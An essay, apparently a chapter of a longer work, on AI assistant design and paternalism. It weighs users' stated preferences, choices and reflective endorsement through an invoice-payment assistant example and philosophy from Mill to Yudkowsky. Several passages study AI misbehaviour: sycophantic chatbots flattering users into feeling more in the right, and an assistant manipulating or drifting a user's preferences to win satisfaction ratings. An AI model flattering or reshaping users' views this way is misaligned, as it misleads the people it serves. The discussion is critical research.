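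Experiments suggest why stated and revealed preferences differ. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot set either to endorse or to disapprove of what they had done. People who got the endorsing version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

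The ratings are good evidence of what people like. It is harder to say whether the flattery harmed them, because in a real conflict the user may have been right and had less to apologize for. The case for harm is stronger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves as someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Endorsement had even larger effects in these experiments, raising people's sense of being right by 62 percent in one and 43 percent in the other. Still, Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone.

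None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot's criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly fills this gap with a study in which 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6 percent picked the flattering AI, compared with the third expected from an even split.

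These people had tried the alternatives, so ignorance of them cannot explain the result. Those who chose the flattering AI tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants sympathy after an argument and knows she is getting it may be choosing well. But many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", and a person who takes flattery for an impartial opinion is mistaken about what she chose. The conversation may also have changed her view of the conflict, in which case her rating partly reflects the AI's influence on her.

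Neither a user's rating nor their decision to return measures the harm to the other person in the argument, who may be waiting for an apology.

### When instructions and choices conflict

An assistant can receive both a person's instructions and a record of their past choices, and the two may conflict. Ellis and Huang found that instructions and choices led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When given both in these cases, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. A company that builds its assistant on one of these models may therefore be deciding, without realizing it, how much weight to give instructions, and should test this before release.

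Suppose the bookkeeper has written "never pay a new supplier without checking with me", but has approved all 40 new suppliers that the assistant has asked about. Her approvals are the better guide to how she will answer the next request, but they are not a good enough reason for the assistant to stop asking. She may have written the rule for the one supplier in a hundred that is fraudulent, and she would probably have approved all 40 whether she checked each one carefully or not at all.

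The company can find out more by auditing the 40 payments. If some went to fraudsters, a model trained on her approvals would learn to repeat her mistakes. If all 40 were genuine, the assistant can show her that record and suggest a looser rule, but it should keep following the one she wrote until she changes it.

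## When a designer may override a user's choice

Suppose the bookkeeper drops her rule about new suppliers and turns off every approval, and the company thinks this is a mistake. It could accept her choice, argue with her, make the setting harder to reach or remove it. Philosophers have debated such cases for more than 150 years, mostly over laws on alcohol, drugs and seat belts, and much of what they say applies to software.

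### Warning and compelling

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people, a rule known as the *harm principle*. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion, though he allowed others to reason with, persuade or entreat the person.

Mill's examples in *On Liberty* help a designer more than the principle alone. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may seize him, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is merely risky, only he can judge whether crossing is worth it, so we may warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

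By this reasoning, the assistant may hold a payment to an account that it knows belongs to a fraudster, since the bookkeeper does not want to pay fraudsters. The ordinary one-in-200 chance that a payment is wrong is more like the risky bridge. The company may tell her about it, but then has to let her take the risk.

Mill also thought the law could make sellers label poisons, because no buyer could want to stay ignorant of what the bottle contains. So the company can show the bookkeeper its error rate when she turns approvals off, without asking her first. Mill was stricter about obstacles, arguing that a tax meant to discourage drinking is a prohibition for people who can't afford it and a penalty for everyone else. Putting a setting behind six menus has a similar effect on a smaller scale, since it stops some users from reaching the setting and inconveniences the rest.

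In his early-1970s essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments behind Mill's position. One is that people know and care about their own interests more than anyone else does, so interference usually goes wrong. This is an empirical claim, and it only partly holds here. The company has seen errors at thousands of firms and knows the error rate better than the bookkeeper does, but she knows better what an hour of her time is worth. So the company has good grounds to correct her beliefs about errors, but poor grounds to correct the trade-off she makes.

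Mill's other argument is that choosing for oneself is part of being an independent person and has value even when the choice is unwise, so data about invoices could not refute this argument.

### Whether she knew what she was choosing

Dworkin later defined paternalism more exactly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or self-determination, without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will benefit the person affected. A company that removes the "never ask" option solely for the bookkeeper's own good meets all three conditions, but a company that removes it because its insurer insists does not meet the third.

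The company might reply that it forces nobody, since she can buy a different assistant. That is a fair point as long as competitors offer the setting, but a much weaker one if a developer trains the same caution into a model that most competitors use, or if a law requires that caution.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg divided paternalism into two kinds, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. *Soft paternalism* allows interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough, for instance because the person was under duress, had the facts wrong, was too upset to think clearly or gave the matter little thought. *Hard paternalism* allows interference even when a choice has none of these defects. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism.

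How voluntary a choice must be depends on how large and how irreversible the harm could be. An absent-minded tap is voluntary enough to approve a $12 subscription, but not to give the assistant standing permission to change suppliers' bank details.

The company often won't know how much thought a customer gave to a setting. Feinberg's rule for the state, which *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes, also permits a temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. The company could use a single screen to tell the bookkeeper that about 12 wrong payments a year will go through, at $300 each, and ask her to confirm. If she does, soft paternalism gives the company no further reason to interfere.

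Feinberg would have thought that forcing an approval prompt on her matters, even if it takes only a few seconds. Malm (2005) quotes his view that people are entitled to absolute control of whatever is within their domain, "however trivial it may be". Arneson calls this absolutism fanaticism. A seat belt rule interferes with a person's life far less than a government that enforces every detail of a religion, and a slight interference can prevent enormous harm. Arneson seems right about a single confirmation before a payment that would empty the firm's account. But a prompt before every invoice interferes much more, because it adds up to a week of work each year.

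### Two ways to disregard a customer

Suppose the bookkeeper values her time at $70 an hour and has read the figures in the customer question proposed earlier. Checking every payment would take 40 hours a year, worth $2,800, and prevent about eight wrong payments, worth $2,400. She turns approvals off. If the company forces them back on and she checks properly, she is $400 a year worse off.

More likely, she will click through the forced prompts. Among Anthropic's paid testers, the catch rate fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, the company would have overruled a choice she understood and stopped only about one wrong payment every 20 months.

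Even at $70 an hour, checking only new suppliers and large payments would be worthwhile for her. The company should tell her so, but she may have reasons for declining that are not included in the calculation.

The opposite policy is to treat a user's repeated approvals as consent to stop asking. Another customer has approved 500 payments in a row, so the company stops asking him. The company hasn't overruled any of his choices, but he never chose to let it pay without asking. Mill wrote that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable" to him, but this customer chose only to pay those 500 invoices.

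Users of AI also have trouble judging when to pay attention. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out that a damaged shovel looks damaged and an aircraft has warning lights, but most AI systems give no reliable sign that they are about to fail. The customer's 500 approvals may therefore be due more to the lack of warnings than to a considered judgment that the assistant is safe.

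The company may also profit from his silence if it charges for each payment. Mill thought alcohol sellers' profit from drunkenness justified restrictions on them that would otherwise violate liberty. A regulator could similarly argue that companies must ask users before giving an AI more autonomy. Asking this customer one clear question would settle the matter, and he might well say yes.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

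Many customers never open the settings menu, so the company has to choose their initial settings. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) discusses a cafeteria director who notices that people take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food at random, to make customers better off, to make them obese, or to match what they would choose on their own. But if the order of the food affects what people choose, they may have no earlier preference for her to match.

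Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Thaler, an economist, conclude that the director can't avoid influencing people and may as well do it for their good, as long as they remain free to choose something else. Such influences later became known as *nudges*. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein proposed testing a nudge by whether it makes people better off, as judged by themselves.

The test is easy to apply when people already know what they want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Luke, who means to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad to get text reminders. Ted wants to stop smoking, and graphic pictures on the packet help him do it. The test is harder to apply to Mary, because she prefers whichever health plan she starts out in, whether it's a cheap one or an expensive one with better coverage.

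Many of the company's customers may be like Mary. They would keep whichever approval setting they started with, on or off, and say they were happy with it. Sunstein concedes that the test cannot be used to pick a default for such people. He suggests looking directly at their welfare, or at what informed people select when they have to choose.

Sunstein and Thaler call a decision inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect willpower. The economist Robert Sugden makes the more basic objection that this assumes people have a consistent set of preferences hidden beneath their mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) compares the assumption to picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and argues that psychology does not support it.

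The invoice company could run into this problem with one sentence on a settings page. A bookkeeper might turn approvals off if she reads that 99.5 percent of payments are correct, but leave them on if she reads that about one payment a month goes wrong. With 200 invoices a month, the two statements are equivalent. If her judgment depends on the wording, the company can't use it to decide which wording is right. Her satisfaction afterward doesn't help much either, because she may read the other statement next week and change her mind.

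Sunstein and Thaler can reply that the company has to make some decision, because approvals must be either on or off when a customer first opens the product. The company could make everyone choose, but Sunstein and Thaler note that this also imposes on people who would rather not choose. The reply is correct, but it justifies only having some default. It does not show that the company knows what is good for the customer, and it does not justify locked or hidden settings, which the company can easily avoid.

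A designer may also be able to correct preferences without assuming that the user has a hidden rational self. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, relies instead on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together. For example, a customer might insist on approving every payment and also on spending no more than ten hours a year doing so. The company can point out that she can't have both and let her decide which to give up.

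Sugden accepts the test for people like Luke, whose goals do not depend on how the options look. For customers with no settled view, the company can ask which wrong guess would be easier to correct. A customer who starts with approvals on and dislikes them will notice on the first day, while one who starts with them off may not discover that she wanted them until the money has gone. This is a good reason to start with approvals on, at least for large payments, and it requires no theory of what she really wants. The company can also be open about its reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default had just as much effect when people knew why it had been chosen.

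### Conly's case for compulsion

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges are too weak. *Against autonomy* (2013), which summarizes her book of the same name, begins with people who want long and healthy lives but eat and smoke in ways that prevent them. According to Sunstein's review of the book, quoted in First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*, Conly would decide whether to use coercion by weighing its harms and benefits, without giving choice any special protection. She applied this approach to New York City's ban on large sodas, which she defended in an op-ed, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

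Her position exposes a weakness in nudging. A bookkeeper careless enough to ignore a warning is the one who most needs help, and a nudge doesn't help her. A rule that the assistant never pays more than $10,000 without approval would take most small firms a few minutes a year to follow, and might save one of them from bankruptcy.

One objection is that people can share a goal and still give it different weight. A bookkeeper who wants both safe payments and free Friday afternoons is not mistaken just because she cares more about her Fridays than the company would. Dworkin finds it easier to defend interfering with people who fail to act on their own priorities than with people who give a consideration a strange weight. He counts himself among those who fail to act, since he agreed that he should wear a seat belt but usually didn't bother.

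A single rule also applies equally to users in different situations. It would restrict even a firm that reviews its account every evening and can recall a payment the next day. The people who write the rules also make mistakes, so Dworkin would require authorities to prove how serious and how likely the harm is, and to use the least restrictive measure that works, even if it costs more.

Conly's own standard counts against frequent prompts, because people stop reading them. It supports a limit on rare, large payments much more strongly. Dworkin reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people would consent to. He argues that because we know we are sometimes rash or ignorant, we would be rational to accept some protection, as a kind of insurance policy, against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Feinberg would still object if the bookkeeper understood the risk and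 refused the protection.

### When somebody else bears the loss

For many agents, the designer can avoid this dispute. An agent that sends emails, pays people or releases software can harm people who never chose its settings. For example, an assistant that emails a customer's bank details to the wrong address harms the customer. The harm principle allows a limit that protects the customer, so the designer doesn't have to justify it on paternalist grounds.

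The bookkeeper may also be an employee, in which case the money at risk belongs to her employer. An employer who prevents her from turning approvals off is protecting the firm, so it doesn't matter whether the restriction is good for her.

However, harm to others does not justify every limit on a user's choice. Mill observed that whoever wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, and that society rightly allows this. The designer still has to show that a limit reduces the harm and that this benefit outweighs the limit's drawbacks. For example, requiring the bookkeeper's approval does little to protect her or her suppliers if she approves without looking.

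People can also easily claim that a choice harms others when their real motive is paternalistic. Dworkin doubts the reasoning of a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle-helmet law on the ground that reckless riders might end up living at public expense. By the court's standard, almost any bad decision harms others, since a firm that loses money may have to dismiss someone. A designer who claims to be protecting third parties should be able to say who they are, and should limit only the actions that expose them to harm. This test would allow a designer to require approval before the assistant emails outsiders, but not before it renames the bookkeeper's own files.

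If customers have knowingly agreed to let an AI handle their bank details, a limit meant to protect them is paternalistic toward them, even though it restricts the firm. Dworkin gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect people who choose to smoke.

### Voting for a rule one does not follow alone

In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes asking students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wilderness valley in California. Many would have enjoyed the resort and few wanted to hike there, yet nearly all opposed building it. Sagoff concluded that people have preferences as consumers about what they want for themselves, and make judgments as citizens about what their community should do. He argued against treating those judgments as wants and measuring them by what people would pay.

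An American judges as a citizen when she wants the government to keep AI under human control, and chooses as a consumer when she lets an agent book her flights.

Even people who think only of themselves can reasonably vote for a rule that they don't follow voluntarily. Imagine 100 firms that do business with one another. A firm that stops checking its agent's work saves $1,000 a year, but the agent's mistakes cost each of the other 99 firms $20, or $1,980 in total. Whatever the others do, each firm is $1,000 better off if it stops checking. But if they all stop, each saves $1,000 and loses $1,980, leaving it $980 worse off than if they had all kept checking.

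An owner can stop checking and still consistently vote for a law that requires checks. Dworkin, following Mill, denies that such a law is paternalistic, because it carries out people's own judgment of their interests when none of them can do so alone. His example is a limit on working hours.

But the law would also bind owners who voted against it. Mill warned that "self-government" in practice means the government "of each by all the rest". If 30 of the 100 owners oppose the law, the other 70 can justify it by the losses that unchecked agents would cause the 70. If the 70 only think that the 30 will regret their own decision, the 70 are being paternalistic even though they won the vote. People who never use agents can also vote for restrictions that would not burden them.

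### Binding oneself

Sometimes the user herself asks for the limit. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his men tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and the economist Thomas Schelling studied everyday versions, such as people who try to keep cigarettes out of their own reach. On a quiet Monday, the bookkeeper could likewise tell the assistant not to let her turn off approvals at the end of the quarter.

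Suppose a user is 300 invoices behind at the end of the quarter and now wants to turn approvals off. Schelling discussed a harder case, in which a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anesthesia during the birth even if she later begs for it. She makes both requests herself, so it is not obvious which one the doctor should obey.

Feinberg holds that the present self has authority over the future, including the power to make binding commitments, but that nobody else may overrule a voluntary choice just because the person will regret it later. In a blog post defending libertarian paternalism, Sunstein similarly argues that government should not forbid a person's "weaker" self from winning, and that people who refuse to save for retirement are within their rights. It therefore matters a great deal for the company whether the bookkeeper asked for the lock.

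Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how many people want this kind of help. In an online survey, Sunstein asked about 200 people whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said yes. Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, however small, and began by telling respondents that many people have one. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrict their own choices. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of their accounts about 3,000 times a week, or once for every 900 users. That doesn't settle how many want help, since most of these gamblers may have no problem, and some who do may not want to stop. But it is a reason to offer customers a lock without assuming that they want one.

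A user's earlier instruction should not always override her later one. On Monday, the bookkeeper expected to be in a hurry, but she did not expect her bank to start verifying suppliers' accounts automatically. If that is why she now wants approvals off, holding her to the old instruction would not serve what she wanted then or what she wants now. Delaying her request until the next morning handles both situations reasonably well, because her haste will probably have passed but the bank's new system will still be there.

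People's power to bind themselves also has limits. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because the seller would give up every later choice. For the same reason, a designer should refuse to make AI autonomy irrevocable, even for a customer who asks for an assistant that nobody can switch off.

An owner who locks the setting for her staff is binding other people, so she can't justify it by appealing to Odysseus, who chose to have himself bound. Elster made a similar correction in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), acknowledging that people who write constitutions often bind others and not themselves.

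### What each intervention requires

| Intervention | In the invoice assistant | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Show the error rate when a user turns approvals off | It is accurate, relevant and quick to read |
| Default | Start with approvals on for large payments | Some default is unavoidable, a wrong guess in this direction does less harm, and users can easily change it |
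| Friction | Ask the user to confirm, or wait until morning, before turning approvals off | Many users decide in haste or by mistake, the possible loss is serious, and the friction ends once they have confirmed |
| Fixed limit to protect others | Require approval for emails that contain customers' bank details | The company can identify who is at risk and show that the limit protects them |
| Fixed limit that the user requested | Keep approvals on at the end of the quarter | She understood the request, and can undo it after a delay |
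| Fixed limit for the user's own good | Never pay more than $10,000 without approval | The loss would be grave and irreversible, and milder measures have failed; Feinberg would still reject it for an informed user |

Friction is the easiest of these to abuse, because a company can keep adding more until it works as a ban. The company can test for this by asking customers who have seen the figures and want approvals off to turn them off, and counting how many succeed within a minute. If most of them give up, the company has imposed a fixed limit and needs the stronger justification.

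## Testing what people would endorse on reflection

The bookkeeper said she wanted the assistant to ask her, then turned its questions off. She may have answered the questionnaire without much thought and changed the setting in a hurry. Many philosophers would therefore say that neither her answer nor the setting settles what she wants, and that a better guide is her reflective endorsement, meaning what she would approve after thinking it through. AI developers use this standard too. In Claude's constitution, for example, Anthropic uses it to judge a user's reliance on Claude.

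The difficulty is that nobody can look up an approval she has never given.

### From second thoughts to ideal advisers

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. He described one addict who wants a drug but also wants to be free of the craving, and another who wants the drug and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt held that the first addict takes the drug against his own will, although an observer would see both men do the same thing.

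A bookkeeper who clicks "approve" without reading the requests, but wishes she were someone who read them, resembles the first addict. Her wish is a good reason to send her fewer and clearer requests. But a second-order desire can be as thoughtless as any other. She may want to be a careful checker only because a former boss praised careful checkers. The philosopher Gary Watson soon asked why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire.

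Peter Railton proposed a higher standard in the 1980s. He argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual one to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

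Michael Smith, who developed a similar account in the 1990s, stressed that the ideal self serves as an adviser rather than an example to copy. Suppose a squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A perfectly rational player would shake hands, but he would advise the angry player to leave. Similarly, a bookkeeper who knew everything would recognize the fraudulent invoices and have no use for the assistant's approval requests. The company therefore has to ask what this ideal bookkeeper would advise for the real one, who doesn't know which invoices are fraudulent and is tired by Friday.

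The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is in it. Giving him box A because he chose it would not help him. The essay proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had matured further together, and only where those wishes agree.

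LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Two of the essay's distinctions are still useful for much less ambitious software. One is *distance*, or how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about box B at once. He would need years of education to accept other wishes, and he would never understand some of them.

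The other distinction is between stopping and starting something. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much stronger evidence to do something in people's name than to prevent something. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, that is a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Similarly, the assistant can hold a payment on a guess that the bookkeeper would object, but it needs more than a guess that she would approve before it sends one.

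### Whether there is one informed viewpoint

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether a fully informed version of a person is possible. Sobel argued that to compare two lives properly, someone would have to know what each is like from the inside. But life in a closed religious community feels the way it does partly because its members know little about other ways to live, and nobody can have that experience while remembering all the alternatives. Rosati added that the facts people notice and care about depend on their temperament. Someone who knew everything about every possible life would have changed so much that the original person might have no reason to take that person's advice.

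How much this matters depends on the size of the question. A bookkeeper can easily keep an error rate and a number of hours in mind. She faces a bigger choice when she decides whether to remain someone who knows every supplier by name or become someone who reads a monthly summary, and each kind of work may change what she values in it.

A company can test for this problem by giving half of a group of volunteers a month with approvals and then a month without, and giving the other half the same two months in reverse order. Everyone would then have tried both. If the two halves still gave different answers, there would be at least two informed viewpoints, and the company could not settle which one to follow by giving people more information.

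### Why anyone should listen to the ideal self

David Enoch raised a different objection in 2005, to theories on which a person's own idealized responses determine what is good or right. He asked why these theories use idealized responses instead of the ones she actually has. We make sure a watch has a good battery because we want it to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, idealized responses can be more accurate than actual ones only if there is something independent for them to be accurate about, and on these theories there isn't.

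Sobel replied that an uninformed person often wants something other than what she will get. Someone who rents a flat she has never seen wants the flat she imagines. Informing her directs her desire at the real flat without requiring any standard of value outside her. Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he again objected that theories of this kind privilege some responses over others and need a justification for doing so.

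For the invoice company, the objection distinguishes correcting the bookkeeper's facts from imagining her with different traits. She wants to pay real suppliers, and whether an invoice is real does not depend on her, so correcting her facts is like changing the battery. The company has no such standard for deciding whether to also imagine her as more patient or fonder of thorough work. If it does, and concludes that this ideal bookkeeper wants approvals, the conclusion came from the patience it added.

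### Who gets to say what she would endorse

People may also still disagree after reflecting. Smith thought that fully rational people would converge on what to want in given circumstances, but nobody has shown that they would. Two bookkeepers can know every fact about the assistant and still differ over what a free afternoon is worth. Their disagreement does no harm if each can choose her own setting, but it matters for a default or a law, because the idea of reflective endorsement includes no rule for combining different people's answers. In Yudkowsky's version, a strong and clear wish among 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 percent, but his essay doesn't say how anyone would measure strength. Group discussion, the subject of the next section, may narrow such disagreements without ending them.

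The most serious danger is political. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can use that claim to justify ignoring or bullying the actual people. A company that earns more when the assistant pays without asking could do the same on a small scale by claiming that well-informed customers would want the assistant to act this way.

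Yudkowsky also advises that, in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky makes an exception for an all-powerful genie, which would not be helping Fred if it warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway, but an invoice assistant is much more like the friend than the genie.

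The best reply to all these objections is to have people actually reflect. The company can show the bookkeeper the figures, let her try the alternatives, record what she decides and ask again later. She can then contradict the company's theory about her, which a hypothetical version of her never does. This is still imperfect, because the company chooses which figures to show and she may be bored. But other people can inspect those figures, repeat the exercise with different ones and see whether her answer changes.

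An AI still has to rely on hypothetical endorsement when it has no time to ask, such as when a user's payment is about to go to a known fraudster. Its guess about what the user would endorse is then a short-distance one in Yudkowsky's sense, and the user can confirm or overrule it the next morning.

### Norms for an assistant's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that preferences of any kind, including informed ones, should be the target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from deeper values, and may have no settled preference between options that are hard to compare. Information and reflection can help someone work out what she wants, but not when her values themselves change, because the new values need not be better informed than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider it far from clear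 how to apply principles based on what an ideal observer or an extrapolated humanity would endorse.

They propose that an AI should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate. On their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone prefers or assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and stays neutral about which is best. It leaves people's values free to change without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others on their behalf.

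Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much of current practice already works this way, although developers describe it differently. When raters compare two answers to train a model, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful. They are applying a standard for assistants rather than reporting what they want in their own lives.

The proposal also gives a say to people whom an individual's reflection leaves out. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Following those answers might maximize users' enjoyment, but a fair agreement could give the copyright holders a veto. Likewise, suppliers could insist that no assistant change their bank details without checking with them, however carefully the bookkeeper had considered the change.

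Role norms are easier to write down than anyone's complete preferences, and people can agree on them while disagreeing about much else. But an assistant can't tell from "Respect the user's values" whether to ask before paying the plumber, so somebody still has to find out what this bookkeeper wants. And because real negotiations are slow and can fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes let an AI follow norms that people *would* have agreed to. That again raises the problem of who speaks for them, this time for a whole society instead of Fred. I think the proposal works best for protecting third parties and ruling out manipulation, and that it has to leave customers' own trade-offs to them.

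### When the AI changes the answer

Asking people after they have used a product is also a problem because the product may have changed what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she later asks for junk food, which she does. The assistant might also have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging. If it does soothe them, Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

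The same thing could happen with approvals. Suppose that in January the bookkeeper rates a month in which the assistant asks her at 2, and a month in which it doesn't at −4. If it stops asking anyway, her view changes after three months. She then rates a month without questions at 5 and a month with them at −3. If it keeps asking, her view stays as it was. Over a year, the totals depend on whose view counts:

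| View that counts | Assistant keeps asking | Assistant stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| Her view in January | 12 × 2 = 24 | 12 × −4 = −48 |
| Her view in each month as it passes | 12 × 2 = 24 | (3 × −4) + (9 × 5) = 33 |
| Her view in December | 12 × 2 = 24 | 12 × 5 = 60 |

An assistant that aims to keep its user satisfied each month would stop asking her, and so would one that aims for a good review from her in December. In both cases she would sincerely endorse the result. She would have objected in January, but by December nobody would be consulting the view she held then.

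The numbers don't show whether this is a bad outcome. She may have learned that errors are rarer than she feared, in which case her view in December is the better one. Or she may have stopped noticing errors, perhaps because the assistant's monthly report shows the hours she saved but not the money she lost. Carroll and colleagues note that, in their own examples, changing the story while keeping exactly the same mathematics can make the same influence seem welcome or sinister.

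Sticking to her first view can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would keep him writing poetry even though it made him miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose users' preferences can change. They find that each objective either rewards the AI for influencing people in ways they may not want or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing. Extrapolated volition falls under one of the eight, in which the AI serves a single privileged viewpoint throughout. They don't object to that if somebody has picked the right viewpoint, but the original problem was how to pick it.

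The most cautious of the eight lets the AI act only if, by every view the person could come to hold, the action leaves her no worse off than doing nothing would. Showing the invoice next to the payment would probably pass, since the bookkeeper would welcome it in both January and December. Ending the questions would fail because she objects to it in January. For a disputed setting like that one, someone has to judge which changes of mind are legitimate.

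*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this difficulty is general, because people form their preferences partly by interacting with the AI. If a developer measures success by whether an AI satisfies the preferences people express, an AI that has shaped what its users want can score the same as one that respects them.

Long use of AI can also weaken the abilities that reflection depends on. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers' data, and about how to do the work without AI, as they relied on it more. A bookkeeper who hasn't opened an invoice in nine months may feel sure that all is well but have little basis for it.

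The company can separate learning from drift to some extent. It could keep a randomly chosen group of willing customers on approvals all year, then in December show them and the customers who stopped approving the same full record of errors and hours. If those who kept approving also decide that approvals aren't worth it, the facts are probably enough to explain the change of mind. If only those who had stopped think so, habit is the likelier cause. The company should also tell customers how their view has changed since January and ask whether they are glad it did.

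### Ways to measure endorsement

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again after one month and six | Whether approval lasts | Whether it lasts because she learned or because she got used to it |
| Show her a log of her own use, then ask | Whether she accepts what she actually does | What she would say if the company had chosen other figures |
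| Ask after an error | Whether approval survives the cost | Whether she is judging the setting or the one loss |
| Let her limit her own future use | Whether she wants to do less of something than she now does | What people want if they don't notice the habit |
| Put a price on the limit | How much she wants it | Whether it matters more to her than to a customer with less money |

Asking again is easy, but the people who disliked the product most may have left. The company should therefore survey former customers too, or approval will seem to rise just because the critics are gone.

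A log works better if it shows the consequences of a person's habits. When Cheng, Lam and colleagues showed people how they had used chatbots, nearly all accepted the description. Few had predicted it, so seeing it corrected their beliefs about themselves. To learn whether the bookkeeper also endorses her habits, the company would have to show her the downsides of those habits and ask whether she wants to continue.

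An answer given right after an error should be compared with other answers. In the customer question proposed earlier, about 12 wrong payments a year go through if the assistant never asks. A bookkeeper who accepted that figure should expect one a month, so she learns almost nothing new from the first $300 loss. If she turns approvals on that afternoon, she may have found that she minds such losses more than she expected, or she may only be upset. To help tell which, the company can ask her again a month later and put the same question to customers who have had no error. It also has to audit some payments itself, because customers who never discover the errors in their payments will keep endorsing the assistant's autonomy.

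Limits people set on themselves are different because people back their answer with an action. In *Digital Addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomized experiment on social media use. Letting some participants limit their own future screen time substantially reduced their use. Temporary payments for using social media less kept reducing use after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Using an economic model, the economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

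According to The Hamilton Project (2026), the experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults and covered six major platforms. The 31 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions and comes from an unusual year and a different technology, so I would not apply it to AI agents, though the method does carry over. An observer who saw only how many hours people spent would have concluded that they wanted to spend all of them, but when given a tool, many of the same people chose to spend fewer.

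The experiment also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Someone who sets no limit may be content, or she may not have noticed a problem. This weakens Sugden's suggestion, described earlier, of counting how many people use such tools, because the count is good evidence only about the people who use them.

The invoice company could offer a random half of its customers a cap on how much the assistant may pay without asking. Lifting the cap would take a day. If many customers set the cap and keep it for months, they want more control than their daily clicks suggest. If they set it and lift it within a week, their first answer was closer to a good intention than to a lasting preference.

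### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

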